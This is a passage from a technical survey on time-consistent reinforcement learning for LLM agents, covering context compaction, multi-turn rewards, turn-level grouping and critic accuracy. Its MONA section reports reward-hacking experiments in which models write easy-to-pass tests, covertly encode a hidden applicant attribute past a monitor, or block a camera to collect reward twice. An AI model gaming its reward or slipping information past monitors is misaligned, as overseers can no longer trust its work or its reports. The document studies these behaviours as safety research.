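*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses PPO with a critic instead of group comparisons. When fewer than 10,240 tokens of context remain, the model writes a summary, and the next segment starts with that summary and the last two turns word for word. Every segment receives the final score. The critic can give each compacted context a different value. The model can also train on each episode on its own, so fast episodes don't have to wait for the slowest one in a group.

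The trainer processes segments separately, and the simplest method puts the final score at the end of each one. With a discount factor below 1, this breaks time consistency. Suppose that in the earlier choice between a short route and a longer, more reliable one, with $\gamma = 0.9995$, both routes lie in the last segment. An update in an earlier segment discounts the score only to the end of that segment, so both routes get the same discount and the update favors the longer one. An update at the branch discounts the score over the tokens that remain in the last segment, so it favors the short one.

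Li and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1, so their runs don't have this reversal, but distance also enters through the way PPO estimates advantages. The usual estimator adds up the changes in the critic's value after a token and multiplies a change $n$ tokens later by $(\gamma\lambda)^n$. The parameter $\lambda$, which Li and colleagues adjust to the length of the response, determines how far the estimate relies on the critic. If the score appears at the end of each segment, it gets too much weight in early segments. Their correction multiplies each advantage by

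$$(\gamma\lambda)^{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens that the model wrote in later segments. The final score then has the weight that matches its true distance.

Li and colleagues call this an approximation, because an exact calculation would have to pass value changes back from later segments to earlier ones, which would prevent parallel processing. The correction also shrinks changes close to the token. If a step in the first segment raises the critic's estimate from 0.4 to 0.6 and the factor is 0.5, an exact calculation would count the immediate gain as 0.2, but the corrected estimate counts it as 0.1. The factor is always positive, so it can't turn credit into blame within an episode, but it gives less weight to early segments and to episodes that continue for a long time afterwards. Even with $\gamma = 1$, training may therefore give more weight to quick outcomes than to slow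 ones.

The table gives results for GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, on 200 problems from SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. All versions could compact their context during the test.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without compaction | 62.5% | 23.6% |
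| With compaction, summaries not trained | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| Full CompactionRL | 66.4% | 26.2% |
| Without the cross-segment correction | 63.0% | 22.5% |
| Without token-level averaging of the loss | 60.0% | 21.3% |
| SUPO, as implemented by Li and colleagues | 61.8% | 21.3% |

The correction improved results by 3.4 and 3.7 points, despite its flaw. Token-level averaging mattered more, as results dropped by about 5 to 6 points without it. That drop doesn't isolate the effect of inconsistency, though. Averaging within each segment can cause the same inconsistency as dividing by the length of each turn, but it also gives a token in a short summary far more weight than one in a long stretch of work.

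Training the summaries themselves added 1.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.5 on Terminal-Bench. For the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, the gains were 1.5 and 7.8 points. The smaller model also did worse when what it could see in testing differed from what it could see in training. After reinforcement learning without compaction, it scored 52.5% on SWE-bench Verified in a single window but 48.2% when the test allowed compaction.

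### How much the summary matters

In a separate test, Li and colleagues kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the acting model and changed only the summarizer. Accuracy on SWE-bench Verified was 49.0% with summaries by Qwen3-30B-A3B, 50.5% with GLM-4.7-Flash's own, and 55.5% with Qwen3.5-27B's. The average episode contained only about one summary, so a single summary can make a large difference. Memory may not account for all of that difference, because the summarizer is also told to include pending tasks and a possible next step, which lets a stronger model contribute its own ideas.

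Summaries grew longer and more detailed with training. A Claude model gave them an average score of 3.52 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 3.30 for a model trained without compaction. Summaries can also be false. In one case, a summary listed an old database failure as the current test result, although a later test run had succeeded. The agent went on debugging a problem that no longer existed and failed the task. Because it trusted the false summary, it could not allow for what it had forgotten in the way that a driver who knows he has forgotten can.

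Li and colleagues also trained a version of GLM-4.5-Air without compaction, using a 160,000-token window. It scored 64.0% on SWE-bench Verified with that window, while CompactionRL scored 66.4% with an 80,000-token window. A longer window therefore did not guarantee better results, although CompactionRL could use up to four windows per episode and so had room for more tokens in total.

### What training the summary can restore

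In the ticket example, a trainable summary solves the problem. The model's best choice is to write "production" in the summary after reading a production ticket, and to follow that note after compaction. The expected score rises from 0.6 to 1, and the plan ranks first at every point. More generally, if the summary can hold everything that affects later tool results and the score, the visible context becomes a complete state and the best policy is time-consistent.

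The model has to learn both to write the note and to use it. Suppose it writes "staging" or "production" at random, regardless of the ticket, and always restarts staging, regardless of the note. Neither writing accurate notes nor following them would raise the reward unless the model did both, so the gradient doesn't teach either. Pretrained models are unlikely to start this way, since they can already read and write ordinary language. But Chen and colleagues found repeated calls next to intact records, which shows that models don't always use the notes they have.

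A summary cannot record a tool call that was discarded before the summary was written. SUPO's mathematical model includes the latest tool call and its result in the text to be summarized, but its code discards both if they push the context over the threshold. This keeps the context short and is harmless if the call was a search. But if the call sent a payment, the model continues from a summary that doesn't mention it. CompactionRL avoids this problem by keeping each call together with its result and starting compaction while there is still room. For actions that cannot safely be repeated, a log outside the model's context is safer than either method.

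Some methods give summaries an extra reward, which can introduce a new inconsistency. *SuffiCE* (2026) adds bonuses for compatibility and length to each summary's advantage, while ordinary actions receive only the outcome advantage. *RECAP* (2026) rewards a summary for low distortion, estimated from a sampled continuation. Suppose a detailed summary leads to success 70% of the time and a brief one 65% of the time, and the brief one earns a bonus of 0.1. The detailed summary scores higher in updates to earlier actions, which ignore the bonus, but the brief one scores higher in updates to the summary itself, at 0.75 against 0.70. Adding the bonus to the whole episode's return would make the two agree, although the goal would still differ from success alone. In *SuffiCE*, the bonuses also provide a training signal when every attempt in a group fails.

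An agent with an inconsistent objective can also use a trainable summary to precommit. Under the hyperbolic discount described earlier, for example, the model first plans to check its work and later prefers to skip the check. A summary written before the reversal could describe the check as one of the user's requirements, which would bind the model later but make the record false. Li and colleagues' grader compares summaries with the original request to score how faithfully they preserve its requirements, and the same comparison would help detect such additions.

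## Episodes with many turns

Chat assistants and agents often work over many turns, with replies from a user, a tool or a simulated world in between. Trainers differ in how many of those turns one reward covers. A summary can carry a task past the end of the context window, but the reward may still cover only part of the task. The next step is to compare where the rewarded episode begins and ends with where the task begins and ends when people run it.

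### One score for the whole interaction

The ideal case extends to many turns if one final score covers all of them and the model keeps the full history. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) sets up conversation training this way. The state is the transcript so far, the action is the next reply, and the score comes after the last turn. The proof covers the user's random replies just as it covers random tool results. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same set-up for search agents, with a reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer.

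The agent may be unable to observe part of the environment, such as whether a key is in a box or a drawer. The history contains everything the agent has observed, so it determines what the agent should believe at each turn. Finding the box empty changes the agent's beliefs but not its preferences, as with a failed test.

Some training methods use judgments of which of two conversations is better instead of scores. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) train on such judgments of complete conversations. The value of a reply is the probability that the finished conversation is preferred to one generated by a comparison policy, minus the KL penalties still to come. The comparison policy always starts from the beginning of the conversation, even when the reply being evaluated comes halfway through.

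The objective stays consistent if the comparison policy's starting point doesn't move along with the model. Suppose raters always prefer the higher-quality conversation, and the comparison policy's conversations all have quality 2.5. After some prefix, the model can play safe and reach quality 2, or take a risk and reach 3 with probability 0.4 and 1 otherwise. The risky continuation wins 40% of comparisons and the safe one wins none. The preference would reverse if the comparison policy instead started from the same prefix and played safe, because the safe continuation would then tie every time, which counts as half a win, while the risky one would still win only 40%.

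With numerical scores, starting both continuations from the same prefix is harmless. In their method REFUEL, Gao and colleagues pick a turn at random, sample two replies there, let the current policy finish both conversations, and train on the difference between the final scores. On average, this difference equals the difference in value between the two replies. Subtracting the other conversation's score shifts every reply's expected score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same.

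### A separate reward for each turn

Suppose a user's request is ambiguous. If the model answers at once, raters give that reply and the next one 0.5 each, for a total of 1.0. If it asks a clarifying question first, they give the question 0.3 and the next reply 0.9, for a total of 1.2. Asking is better over both turns, but if the trainer updates each turn only on its own rating, the model learns to answer at once, because 0.5 is higher than 0.3.

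This objective has a constant horizon of one turn. The second reply's rating has zero weight at the first turn and full weight at the second, so the weights fail Lattimore and Hutter's criterion. The failure is mild because the first turn's objective does not depend on the second reply, so it does not conflict with the second turn's objective. Lattimore and Hutter's agent with the two-step window always planned to collect at the next step and then changed its plan. With a one-turn horizon, the model makes no plan for the next turn that it could later abandon, and it has no reason to constrain its later choices. It still loses 0.2 by not asking.

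Rating every turn still gives a consistent objective if each turn's update counts that turn's rating and all later ones, in which case asking is worth 1.2.

Preference training on single replies often has a short horizon. Shani and colleagues point out that raters can hardly judge a clarifying question without seeing how the user responds and what the chatbot does next. Similarly, a seller's high opening price can look bad on its own but be part of a good strategy.

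Gao and colleagues describe a related practice, in which the trainer treats all earlier turns as fixed context and trains the model only on the last reply, so the episode begins at the last turn. The objective is consistent within that episode, but there is a learning error because the earlier turns come from another policy, and the model learns to respond to histories unlike those it will produce itself.

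Training over whole conversations did better in both sets of experiments. In a simulated lesson between a teacher and a student, Shani and colleagues' multi-turn methods clearly outperformed single-turn ones. Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with another model playing the user. In long conversations, the trained model outperformed an untuned 70-billion-parameter model from a newer release. These comparisons measure the combined benefit of a longer horizon and of training on the model's own histories.

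He et al. give a different reason for moving from single steps to whole episodes. After single-step training, their Minecraft agent predicted individual actions accurately but relied too heavily on particular kinds of action, such as high-level commands or raw mouse movements. This reliance limited its exploration and made long tasks harder. Single-step training caused a learning problem as well as shortening the horizon.

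### Shortening the horizon for safety

A short horizon can also be a safety measure. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses one to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward through several steps that its designers would not want. The method trains each step only on that step's reward, which includes an overseer's approval. The overseer gives this approval by predicting how useful the step will be, without seeing what follows.

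In the clarifying example, an overseer who expects the question to improve the next reply by 0.4 could add 0.4 to its rating. Asking would score 0.7 against 0.5, and the model would learn to ask because of the overseer's foresight, even though its update still ignores the next turn's rating. If the approvals all follow one plan, successive turns will be consistent. If the overseer approves the question because a detailed answer should follow, and then approves a brief answer, the inconsistency comes from the approvals.

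Farquhar and colleagues prove that at each step the agent has an incentive to control its present state and reward, but no incentive to control later ones. An agent under ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control all of them. They tested the difference in three environments:

- **Writing tests, then code.** A model earned reward for valid tests and then for code that passed them. With ordinary training it wrote tests that were easy to pass, so its measured reward was high but its code did badly on independent tests. With MONA its measured reward was lower and its code was better.
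- **Reviewing loans.** A model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text. The correct decision matched nationality every time and the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, which a monitor missed. With MONA it did about as well as possible without that information.
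- **Pushing boxes past a camera.** In a small grid world, an agent could block a camera and collect the same reward twice. The fully short-sighted agent did not learn this trick, but agents with longer horizons did.

The approval has to stay independent of outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried computing the approval by having a frozen model make the decision and scoring the result. The hacking returned because the summarizing model learned to influence the frozen model.

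The grid-world experiment also used horizons between one step and the whole task. These intermediate horizons are riskier for time consistency than a horizon of one, because a window of several steps that moves with the agent can produce an outright reversal. They can still be useful when the approval is poor, since the agent in the experiment needed a longer horizon to finish the task when approval was noisier.

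MONA does not prevent one-step hacks, such as writing code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. It can also reduce performance, because the model will not learn a good strategy if the overseer does not see its value. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for early 2025 systems, and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

### The same state after different histories

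GiGPO mixes discounts, which can reverse a preference. It also compares turns that reach the same environment state by different routes, which can be misleading if the route still matters.

Suppose an agent stands at a kitchen counter holding a cup that it must wash and put away. The scene has the same description whether or not the agent has washed the cup. The two histories are equally common, and the agent chooses between the cupboard and the sink with equal probability.

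| History | Choice | Chance of success | Advantage within that history | Advantage with histories pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washed | Cupboard | 0.9 | +0.1 | +0.35 |
| Washed | Sink | 0.7 | −0.1 | +0.15 |
| Not washed | Cupboard | 0 | −0.3 | −0.55 |
| Not washed | Sink | 0.6 | +0.3 | +0.05 |

Pooling changes every advantage, but it doesn't change the gap between the two choices within each history, which is 0.2 in one and 0.6 in the other. If the model can see whether it washed the cup, pooling therefore adds noise but the gradient is still right on average, for the same reason that GRPO's shared advantages are. If the model cannot see this, it has to use one rule for both histories. Going to the sink succeeds 65% of the time and going to the cupboard 45%, so training favours the sink. Separate groups would not fix this problem of forgotten context, because the model would still lack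 the missing information.

Pooling is harmless when the matched state includes everything that affects later events and the score. This includes the time left, which is easy to overlook. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks with a limit of 50 steps, an agent in the same room has very different chances of success at step 5 and at step 48.

Two details of GiGPO add errors even when the model sees its history. First, dividing by a group's standard deviation changes how much each group counts, as it does for groups formed at branches. Second, an attempt can visit the same state twice, so its result enters the comparison twice. The average then depends partly on the choice being evaluated, because a choice that leads back to the state adds another copy of the attempt's own result. This bias shrinks as the number of attempts grows, but GiGPO's experiments used groups of only eight.

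*Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how far GiGPO's advantages differ from those computed in groups with the same state and recent history. The differences were notable, and they were larger for GRPO's whole-attempt advantages. As the table shows, an advantage can differ from the ideal value without biasing the gradient, so these measurements overstate the harm to training.

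Their method, HGPO, forms several groups for each turn, requiring zero, one, two or more earlier states to match. It gives more weight to groups that require more matches. With a memory of two turns, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The next table gives success rates on WebShop, a simulated online shop, for models that saw only the latest two or four turns.

| Model and memory | GiGPO | HGPO |
|---|---|---|
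| 1.5B, two turns | 66.5% | 71.5% |
| 1.5B, four turns | 73.2% | 78.1% |
| 7B, two turns | 77.6% | 78.5% |
| 7B, four turns | 77.8% | 79.3% |

For the small model, a longer memory helped GiGPO at least as much as better groups did. When He and colleagues removed the history-matched groups for the small model with a two-turn memory, success on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks fell from 90.2% to 85.2%, but success on WebShop rose from 71.5% to 73.2%.

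Exact matching can leave most turns without a match, because few share much history. With a four-turn memory, only 19% of turns in ALFWorld and 9% in WebShop had a match for all four earlier states. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a turn with a unique context gets no turn-level signal. Training on exact matches alone failed in He and colleagues' experiments. *BLPO* (2026) instead groups turns by an abstract description of task progress, which would separate the washed cup from the unwashed one if the description recorded washing.

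GiGPO did much better than GRPO in its original tests, despite its imperfect comparisons. For a 1.5B model, *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* gives success rates of 86.1% with GiGPO and 72.8% with GRPO on ALFWorld, and 67.4% and 56.8% respectively on WebShop. These GiGPO results are for the version that does not divide by the standard deviation.

### Advantages for turns or for tokens

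A trainer with a critic can estimate an advantage for each token or for each whole turn. Without a discount, this choice does not change the objective, and neither does treating a whole response as one action.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Turn-PPO* that a critic learns more easily from whole turns than from single tokens. The state grows one token at a time within a reply, but between replies it grows by a whole block of text from the environment. Their critic estimates a value once per turn, and every token in the reply shares the resulting advantage. The table gives average rewards on WebShop and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

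| Task and model | GRPO | PPO by token | PPO by turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Li and colleagues tried removing the division by the standard deviation, dropping the KL penalty and using more varied questions, but GRPO still collapsed on WebShop. Turn-PPO's advantage over the token-level version is clear on Sokoban but small on WebShop. The advantage may not come entirely from the critic, because Turn-PPO also clips a whole reply at once, which blocks large changes to the policy. Li and colleagues also recommend a mild discount per turn but none per token, so the two versions may have optimized slightly different objectives.

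Group Turn Policy Optimization gives each turn its own return without a critic. Ding and colleagues report an average of 51.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.8% for GRPO. In a separate ablation on two benchmarks, turn-level rewards alone raised the average from 43.9% to 46.2%. These rewards changed the goal as well as how credit is assigned to turns. In the GRPO reward they describe, a formatting error in any turn reduces the whole score to zero. Their turn-level version subtracts 0.1 at the turn where the error occurs, so a correct answer after one such error earns 0.9 in total. That goal is time-consistent because past penalties are the same for every continuation, but the gain in accuracy may come partly from the smaller penalty.

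Reweighting a turn's advantage by what happens later can break consistency. In *Self-Credit*, the model writes summaries that cite important earlier turns, and the trainer increases the advantages of cited turns in successful attempts. Suppose search A leads to success 60% of the time and the model never cites it, while search B leads to success 50% of the time and the model always cites it. Suppose also that a success has an advantage of 0.5 and a failure −0.5, and that citation doubles the advantage of a success. The search turn's average advantage is then 0.1 for A and 0.25 for B, so updates to that turn favour B. Updates to earlier turns that the model does not cite favour actions that lead to A, because A succeeds more often.

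Yin and colleagues reduce this risk by removing a turn's bonus when a failed attempt cites a matching turn. In the example, that would usually remove B's bonus, except in small groups where every attempt with B happens to succeed. With an 8-billion-parameter model, Self-Credit scored 8.5 points above the strongest baseline on BrowseComp-Plus, a difference of about seven of the 83 test questions.

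### Beliefs that drift

An agent can have the whole history and still misread it. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions*, describe an agent that is sure a key is in a box, opens the box, finds it empty, and keeps searching there. They call the growing gap between the agent's beliefs and the actual state of the world belief drift. This kind of drift doesn't change how the agent's objective ranks the options, so it is a learning error, like the repeated tool calls that Chen and colleagues found even when the records were intact.

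ReBel, a method by Tang and colleagues, has the model write its beliefs as a list of true-or-false statements before it reasons and acts. The trainer rewards the share of checkable statements that the next observation supports. If a statement becomes checkable only later, the trainer assigns the credit to the turn where the model wrote it. The method also compares turns with the same written beliefs instead of turns with the same environment state.

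ReBel's belief reward changes the goal. The model can earn more of this reward with each extra turn, which could encourage it to prolong an episode, although the average episode shrank from 29.9 steps to 9.2 during training. The changed goal would stay consistent over time if there were no discount, because the belief rewards and the final score would keep the same relative weights throughout. With a discount, ReBel has the same problem as GiGPO, because both add a discounted term for the turn to an undiscounted term for the whole attempt.

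Grouping by written belief can cause a separate inconsistency, because the belief is part of the model's output. Suppose that after one history, writing belief X leads to success 60% of the time and writing Y leads to success 50% of the time. Across all histories in which the model writes them, X averages 80% and Y averages 40%. The turn's term compares each belief with its own average, giving X −0.2 and Y +0.1, so it favours Y by 0.3. The term for the whole attempt favours X by 0.1, so with equal weights and no normalization the update at this turn favours Y by 0.2. Updates to earlier turns still favour a continuation with X. This conflict would disappear if the history always determined which belief the model wrote. Tang and colleagues did not measure how often it arises.

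Whatever its effect on consistency, ReBel performed well. A 1.5B model reached 93.2% on ALFWorld and 75.1% on WebShop, although its average WebShop score, which gives partial credit, was lower than GiGPO's (79.8 against 83.5). An ablation on ALFWorld separates the parts:

| Training, all from the same supervised start | Success on ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.9% |
| With written beliefs | 78.1% |
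| With belief groups and turn-level advantages | 93.0% |
| With the belief reward | 96.9% |

Rewarding accurate beliefs, the last step, added 3.9 points. This is less than the standard deviation of 4.1 points between the main runs, so the benefit is uncertain. Writing the beliefs down and comparing individual turns helped much more. In He and colleagues' experiments, GiGPO with a four-turn memory reached 93.3% on ALFWorld with a model of the same size and no written beliefs. The set-ups may differ, but letting the model see more of the history may give much of the same benefit as written beliefs.

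### Tasks that outlast the episode

A return adds up rewards only until the episode ends, so later rewards have zero weight. This matters when a task continues in a new session. Suppose a coding agent can build a feature quickly, with a 90% chance of passing its tests, or carefully, with an 85% chance. In a later session, a user asks for an extension, which succeeds 40% of the time on the quick version and 80% of the time on the careful one. A trainer who scores each session separately favours the quick version. If each success earns a reward of 1, the expected total over both sessions is 1.30 for the quick version and 1.65 for the careful one.

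Each session's objective is consistent within that session, but no objective covers both sessions. The later session's result has zero weight until that session starts and full weight afterwards, so the sequence of objectives fails Lattimore and Hutter's criterion. As with separate rewards for each turn, the earlier objective doesn't depend on the later result, so it gives the agent no reason to obstruct the next session or to leave it good notes.

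The opposite mismatch occurs when training covers more turns than users stay for. In the clarifying example, suppose the user leaves after the first reply with probability $q$. Asking lowers the reward by 0.2 now and adds 0.4 if the user stays, so it is worthwhile only if $q$ is below one half. A model trained on conversations that always continue would ask too often. The training objective is still consistent, but it is wrong for those users. If users leave with the same probability after every turn, the right objective discounts later rewards exponentially, by a factor of $1-q$ per turn, and is also consistent.

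A model may take account of what happens after an episode even if its training objective covers only that episode. Farquhar and colleagues note that training on next-token prediction produces coherent paragraphs, and that a model may pursue a multi-step hack because of its learned character even if reinforcement learning never rewarded the hack. Habits from earlier training can therefore lead a model to pursue the same goal across sessions. A developer can train for the longer task directly by scoring the linked sessions together and treating the notes passed between them as actions, as SUPO does with summaries inside an episode.

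## Critics, shared parameters and how to test a trained model

The last step of the audit checks what the network learned, since a time-consistent objective does not guarantee a time-consistent model. In a PPO run, this check should start with the critic, because its errors can enter every advantage estimate.

### What λ does to the credit

PPO's usual advantage estimator, which CompactionRL corrects across segments, is generalised advantage estimation (GAE). It comes from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. With no discount, the estimate for token $t$ is

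$$\hat A_t = \sum_{n\ge 0}\lambda^n\,\delta_{t+n}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

With a single final reward, each $\delta$ except the last is the change in the critic's value from one prefix to the next. The last $\delta$ is the final score minus the critic's last value. At $\lambda = 1$ the $\delta$s from $s_t$ onward add up to the final score minus $V(s_t)$, so the critic serves only as a baseline. At $\lambda = 0$ the advantage estimate is just the next $\delta$.

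If the critic is exact, $\lambda$ affects only the noise in the advantage estimate. The true values form a martingale, so every change in value after the present token averages zero, whatever weight $\lambda$ gives it. The estimate therefore averages to the first change, which is the token's true advantage.

The other extreme is a critic that outputs 0 for every prefix. All the changes are zero except the last, which equals the final score, so a token $n$ steps before the end is credited with $\lambda^n$ times the score. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a reward 100 tokens away keeps 0.6% of its weight. Schulman and colleagues describe $\lambda$ as an extra discount on rewards that the critic has already reshaped. This critic does no reshaping, so a fixed $\lambda$ acts like an ordinary discount factor, which changes the goal but keeps it consistent.

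Real critics fall between these extremes. Schulman and colleagues point out that a $\lambda$ below 1 biases the gradient only if the critic is inaccurate, whereas a discount factor below 1 biases it even if the critic is perfect. An auditor checking for bias can therefore ignore the critic's accuracy when $\lambda = 1$, though an inaccurate critic can still add noise. *T1* (2026), which trains an agent for command-line tasks with a full-size critic, sets both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1.

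### When λ depends on length

A fixed $\lambda$ leaves early tokens in a long response with almost no direct signal from the outcome. *VAPO* (2025) therefore adjusts $\lambda$ to the length $L$ of the response:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}.$$

The outcome's weight at the first token is then about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, regardless of response length. This removes one distortion but can cause a preference reversal if the critic is poor.

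In this example, $\alpha = 1.5$ and the critic always outputs 0. Two responses share their first 90 tokens. One ends at token 100 and succeeds with probability 0.6, and the other ends at token 1,000 and succeeds with probability 0.9. The table shows the average credit each response contributes to a token.

| Token receiving credit | Short response | Long response |
|---|---|---|
| Token 0 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
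| Token 90 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

At token 0, both outcomes have a weight of about 0.51, so the long response brings more credit because it is more reliable. At token 90, where the responses branch, the short response has 10 tokens left and its outcome has a weight of 0.94, while the long one has 910 tokens left and a weight of 0.55. Updates to early tokens therefore favour prefixes that lead to the long response, and updates at the branch favour the short one.

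A critic has to be badly wrong for this reversal to happen. If it gave every prefix the same value, above about 0.18, the long response would be ahead at both points. Overestimates can cause the opposite reversal, because they create a penalty that shrinks with distance. Suppose the critic always outputs 1 and the long response succeeds only half the time. The short response is ahead at token 0 (−0.20 against −0.26), but the long one is ahead at token 90 (−0.27 against −0.37).

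Training the critic until it is accurate removes these reversals, so under the four verdicts they count as estimation errors. A smaller distortion remains even with an exact critic. $\lambda$ depends on the response's length, which isn't known until the response ends, so later changes in value no longer average zero once $\lambda$ weights them. If the policy takes each route half the time in the first example, the exact value rises or falls by 0.15 at the branch. At token 0, the rise has a weight of 0.94 and the fall a weight of 0.55, so token 0 gets about 0.03 too much credit. A first token leading to this branch, where success averages 0.75, would then beat one leading to a response of fixed length with a 0.76 chance of success. More data would not correct this. It is a slight inconsistency, because the two changes are weighted unequally at token 0 but equally at the branch.

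Published settings differ widely in how much they rely on the critic. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses $\alpha$ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5, which give the outcome a weight at the first token of 0.000045, 0.14 and 0.51. The best value in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) was 0.4, for a weight of about 0.08. *VAPO* itself uses 0.05, for a weight of about two billionths, so the training signal for the earliest tokens comes almost entirely from the critic.

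### How accurate critics are

A trainer can easily get an accurate reference value for any text prefix by having the model complete it many times and counting the successes. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) did this with 256 completions per prefix for a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The share of the PPO critic's values that fell within 0.05 of the measured success rate started low and reached only about 65%. For most of training, the critic was also little better than chance at identifying the best of five possible next steps.

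The same critics looked healthy by the standard measure. Explained variance, which *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) defines as

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R - V(s))}{\mathrm{Var}(R)},$$

was between 0.7 and 0.9 in Kazemnejad and colleagues' runs. A critic can reach that range without tracking a response at all. Suppose half the prompts have a success rate of 0.95 and half a rate of 0.05, and the critic outputs the prompt's rate at every token. Its explained variance is 0.81, yet it gives no token any credit until the score arrives. Nor does a low figure prove that a critic is bad, since even exact values leave variance unexplained while the outcome is still uncertain.

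*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports critics of roughly this kind and names the problem value flattening. Measured success rates often jumped from one reasoning step to the next, while the critic's values hardly moved and sometimes moved the wrong way. In a simulated maze, where the true values are known, critics became flatter and less accurate as the maze grew. Li and colleagues plotted individual responses selected for large jumps, but the critic's changes also clustered near zero in their wider comparison.

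They trace part of the problem to the critic's training loss. Every prefix of a response has the same target, the final score $R$, and the average squared error over a response of $T$ tokens splits into two parts:

$$\frac1T\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac1T\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2,$$

where $v_t$ is the critic's value at token $t$ and $\bar v$ is the average. The last term penalizes any variation within the response. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the value that minimizes the expected squared error at a given prefix is still the true success rate there. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the critic would learn the jumps. The other cause they identify concerns learning itself. Neighbouring prefixes differ by one token and produce nearly the same gradient, so training on all of them pushes their values up or down together.

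Critics also tend to become less accurate towards the end of a response. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest this is because early steps resemble the training data and later ones are more varied. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) reports that the error of PPO's critic generally grows as the response proceeds. In *TPPO*, a critic trained to model how values change along a response had a lower error than PPO's at every position tested, but its error also grew towards the end.

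### What repairs a critic

Early fixes addressed critics that were wrong from the first update. Developers often initialized the critic from a reward model, which had learned to score only complete texts and gave unfinished ones low scores. The critic's values therefore rose as a response grew, so each token seemed to improve the outcome. Early tokens received the most false credit, and Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that responses became shorter and accuracy fell.

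Their method, VC-PPO, first trains the critic on responses from a fixed policy. It then uses $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets and a smaller $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages. On AIME problems with an 8K context, PPO scored 5.6% and GRPO scored 35.8%. VC-PPO scored 29.4% without the separate values of $\lambda$ and 41.9% with them. *VAPO* added length-adjusted $\lambda$ and several other changes, and reached 60.4 on AIME 2024.

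Yuan and colleagues argue that the policy's advantages can use any critic without additional bias. This holds for the critic's value at the current prefix, which only shifts the baseline. When $\lambda$ is below 1, though, the estimate also contains the critic's values at later prefixes, which depend on the token being judged and so can add bias. Their experiments show that some bias can be worth accepting. With the critic's targets fixed, the policy scored highest at $\lambda = 0.99$, with 41.9%, compared with 29.4% at $\lambda = 1$. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* found a different trade-off. A fixed $\lambda$ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest but led to a marked decline on validation problems, while $\lambda = 1$ avoided that decline but learned more slowly.

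Replacing the critic with fresh completions avoids the bias. VinePPO generates nine extra completions from each reasoning step and uses their average score as the step's value. Each update with VinePPO took up to twice as long as with PPO for the 7B model and up to five times as long for a 1.1B model, but both models still reached PPO's best accuracy in less total time.

Several methods from 2026 keep the critic and change how it learns:

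- **Fewer training positions.** Li and colleagues apply the critic's loss at only three well-separated prefixes per response. This cut its squared error by 36%, 11% and 21% at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through.
- **Extra information.** The critic in *Privy to the Foil* has access to information that the policy lacks. At the last position tested, it ranked pairs of prefixes correctly about 94% of the time, compared with 78% for PPO's critic. Wei and colleagues note that such a critic adds no bias as a baseline if the extra information is independent of the current token, given the prefix. A reference answer written in advance meets this condition.
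- **Generated estimates.** *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that generative critics had substantially lower errors than standard ones at every model size tested.

A developer who already has a reward model can also train it to serve as the critic. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, adds two terms to the reward model's loss. One pulls the score at each token towards the final score, and the other pulls it towards the score at the next token. A 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy at picking the better of two responses from their first halves rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while its accuracy on full responses stayed the same. A 1.7-billion-parameter model improved only from 52.3% to 57.6% on first halves. Using one such model, unchanged, as both reward model and critic in PPO reduced peak GPU memory by 27% and time per step by 19%.

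The intermediate scores are still not exact expectations of the final score. The final score tended to be more extreme than the intermediate score, in the same direction, so the scores moved too little, as flattened values do. Using the reward model as a critic also reduces time consistency. The model predicts only the final score, not the KL penalties still to come, which is partly why Nikulkov put the penalty in the loss. The penalty therefore has a one-token horizon, although the harm is probably slight with a coefficient of only 0.001.

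Larger batches reduce noise but leave a critic's bias in place. Wei and colleagues describe this with the cosine between a batch's gradient and the true one, which is 1 when they point the same way. For a batch of $B$ responses it is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}},$$

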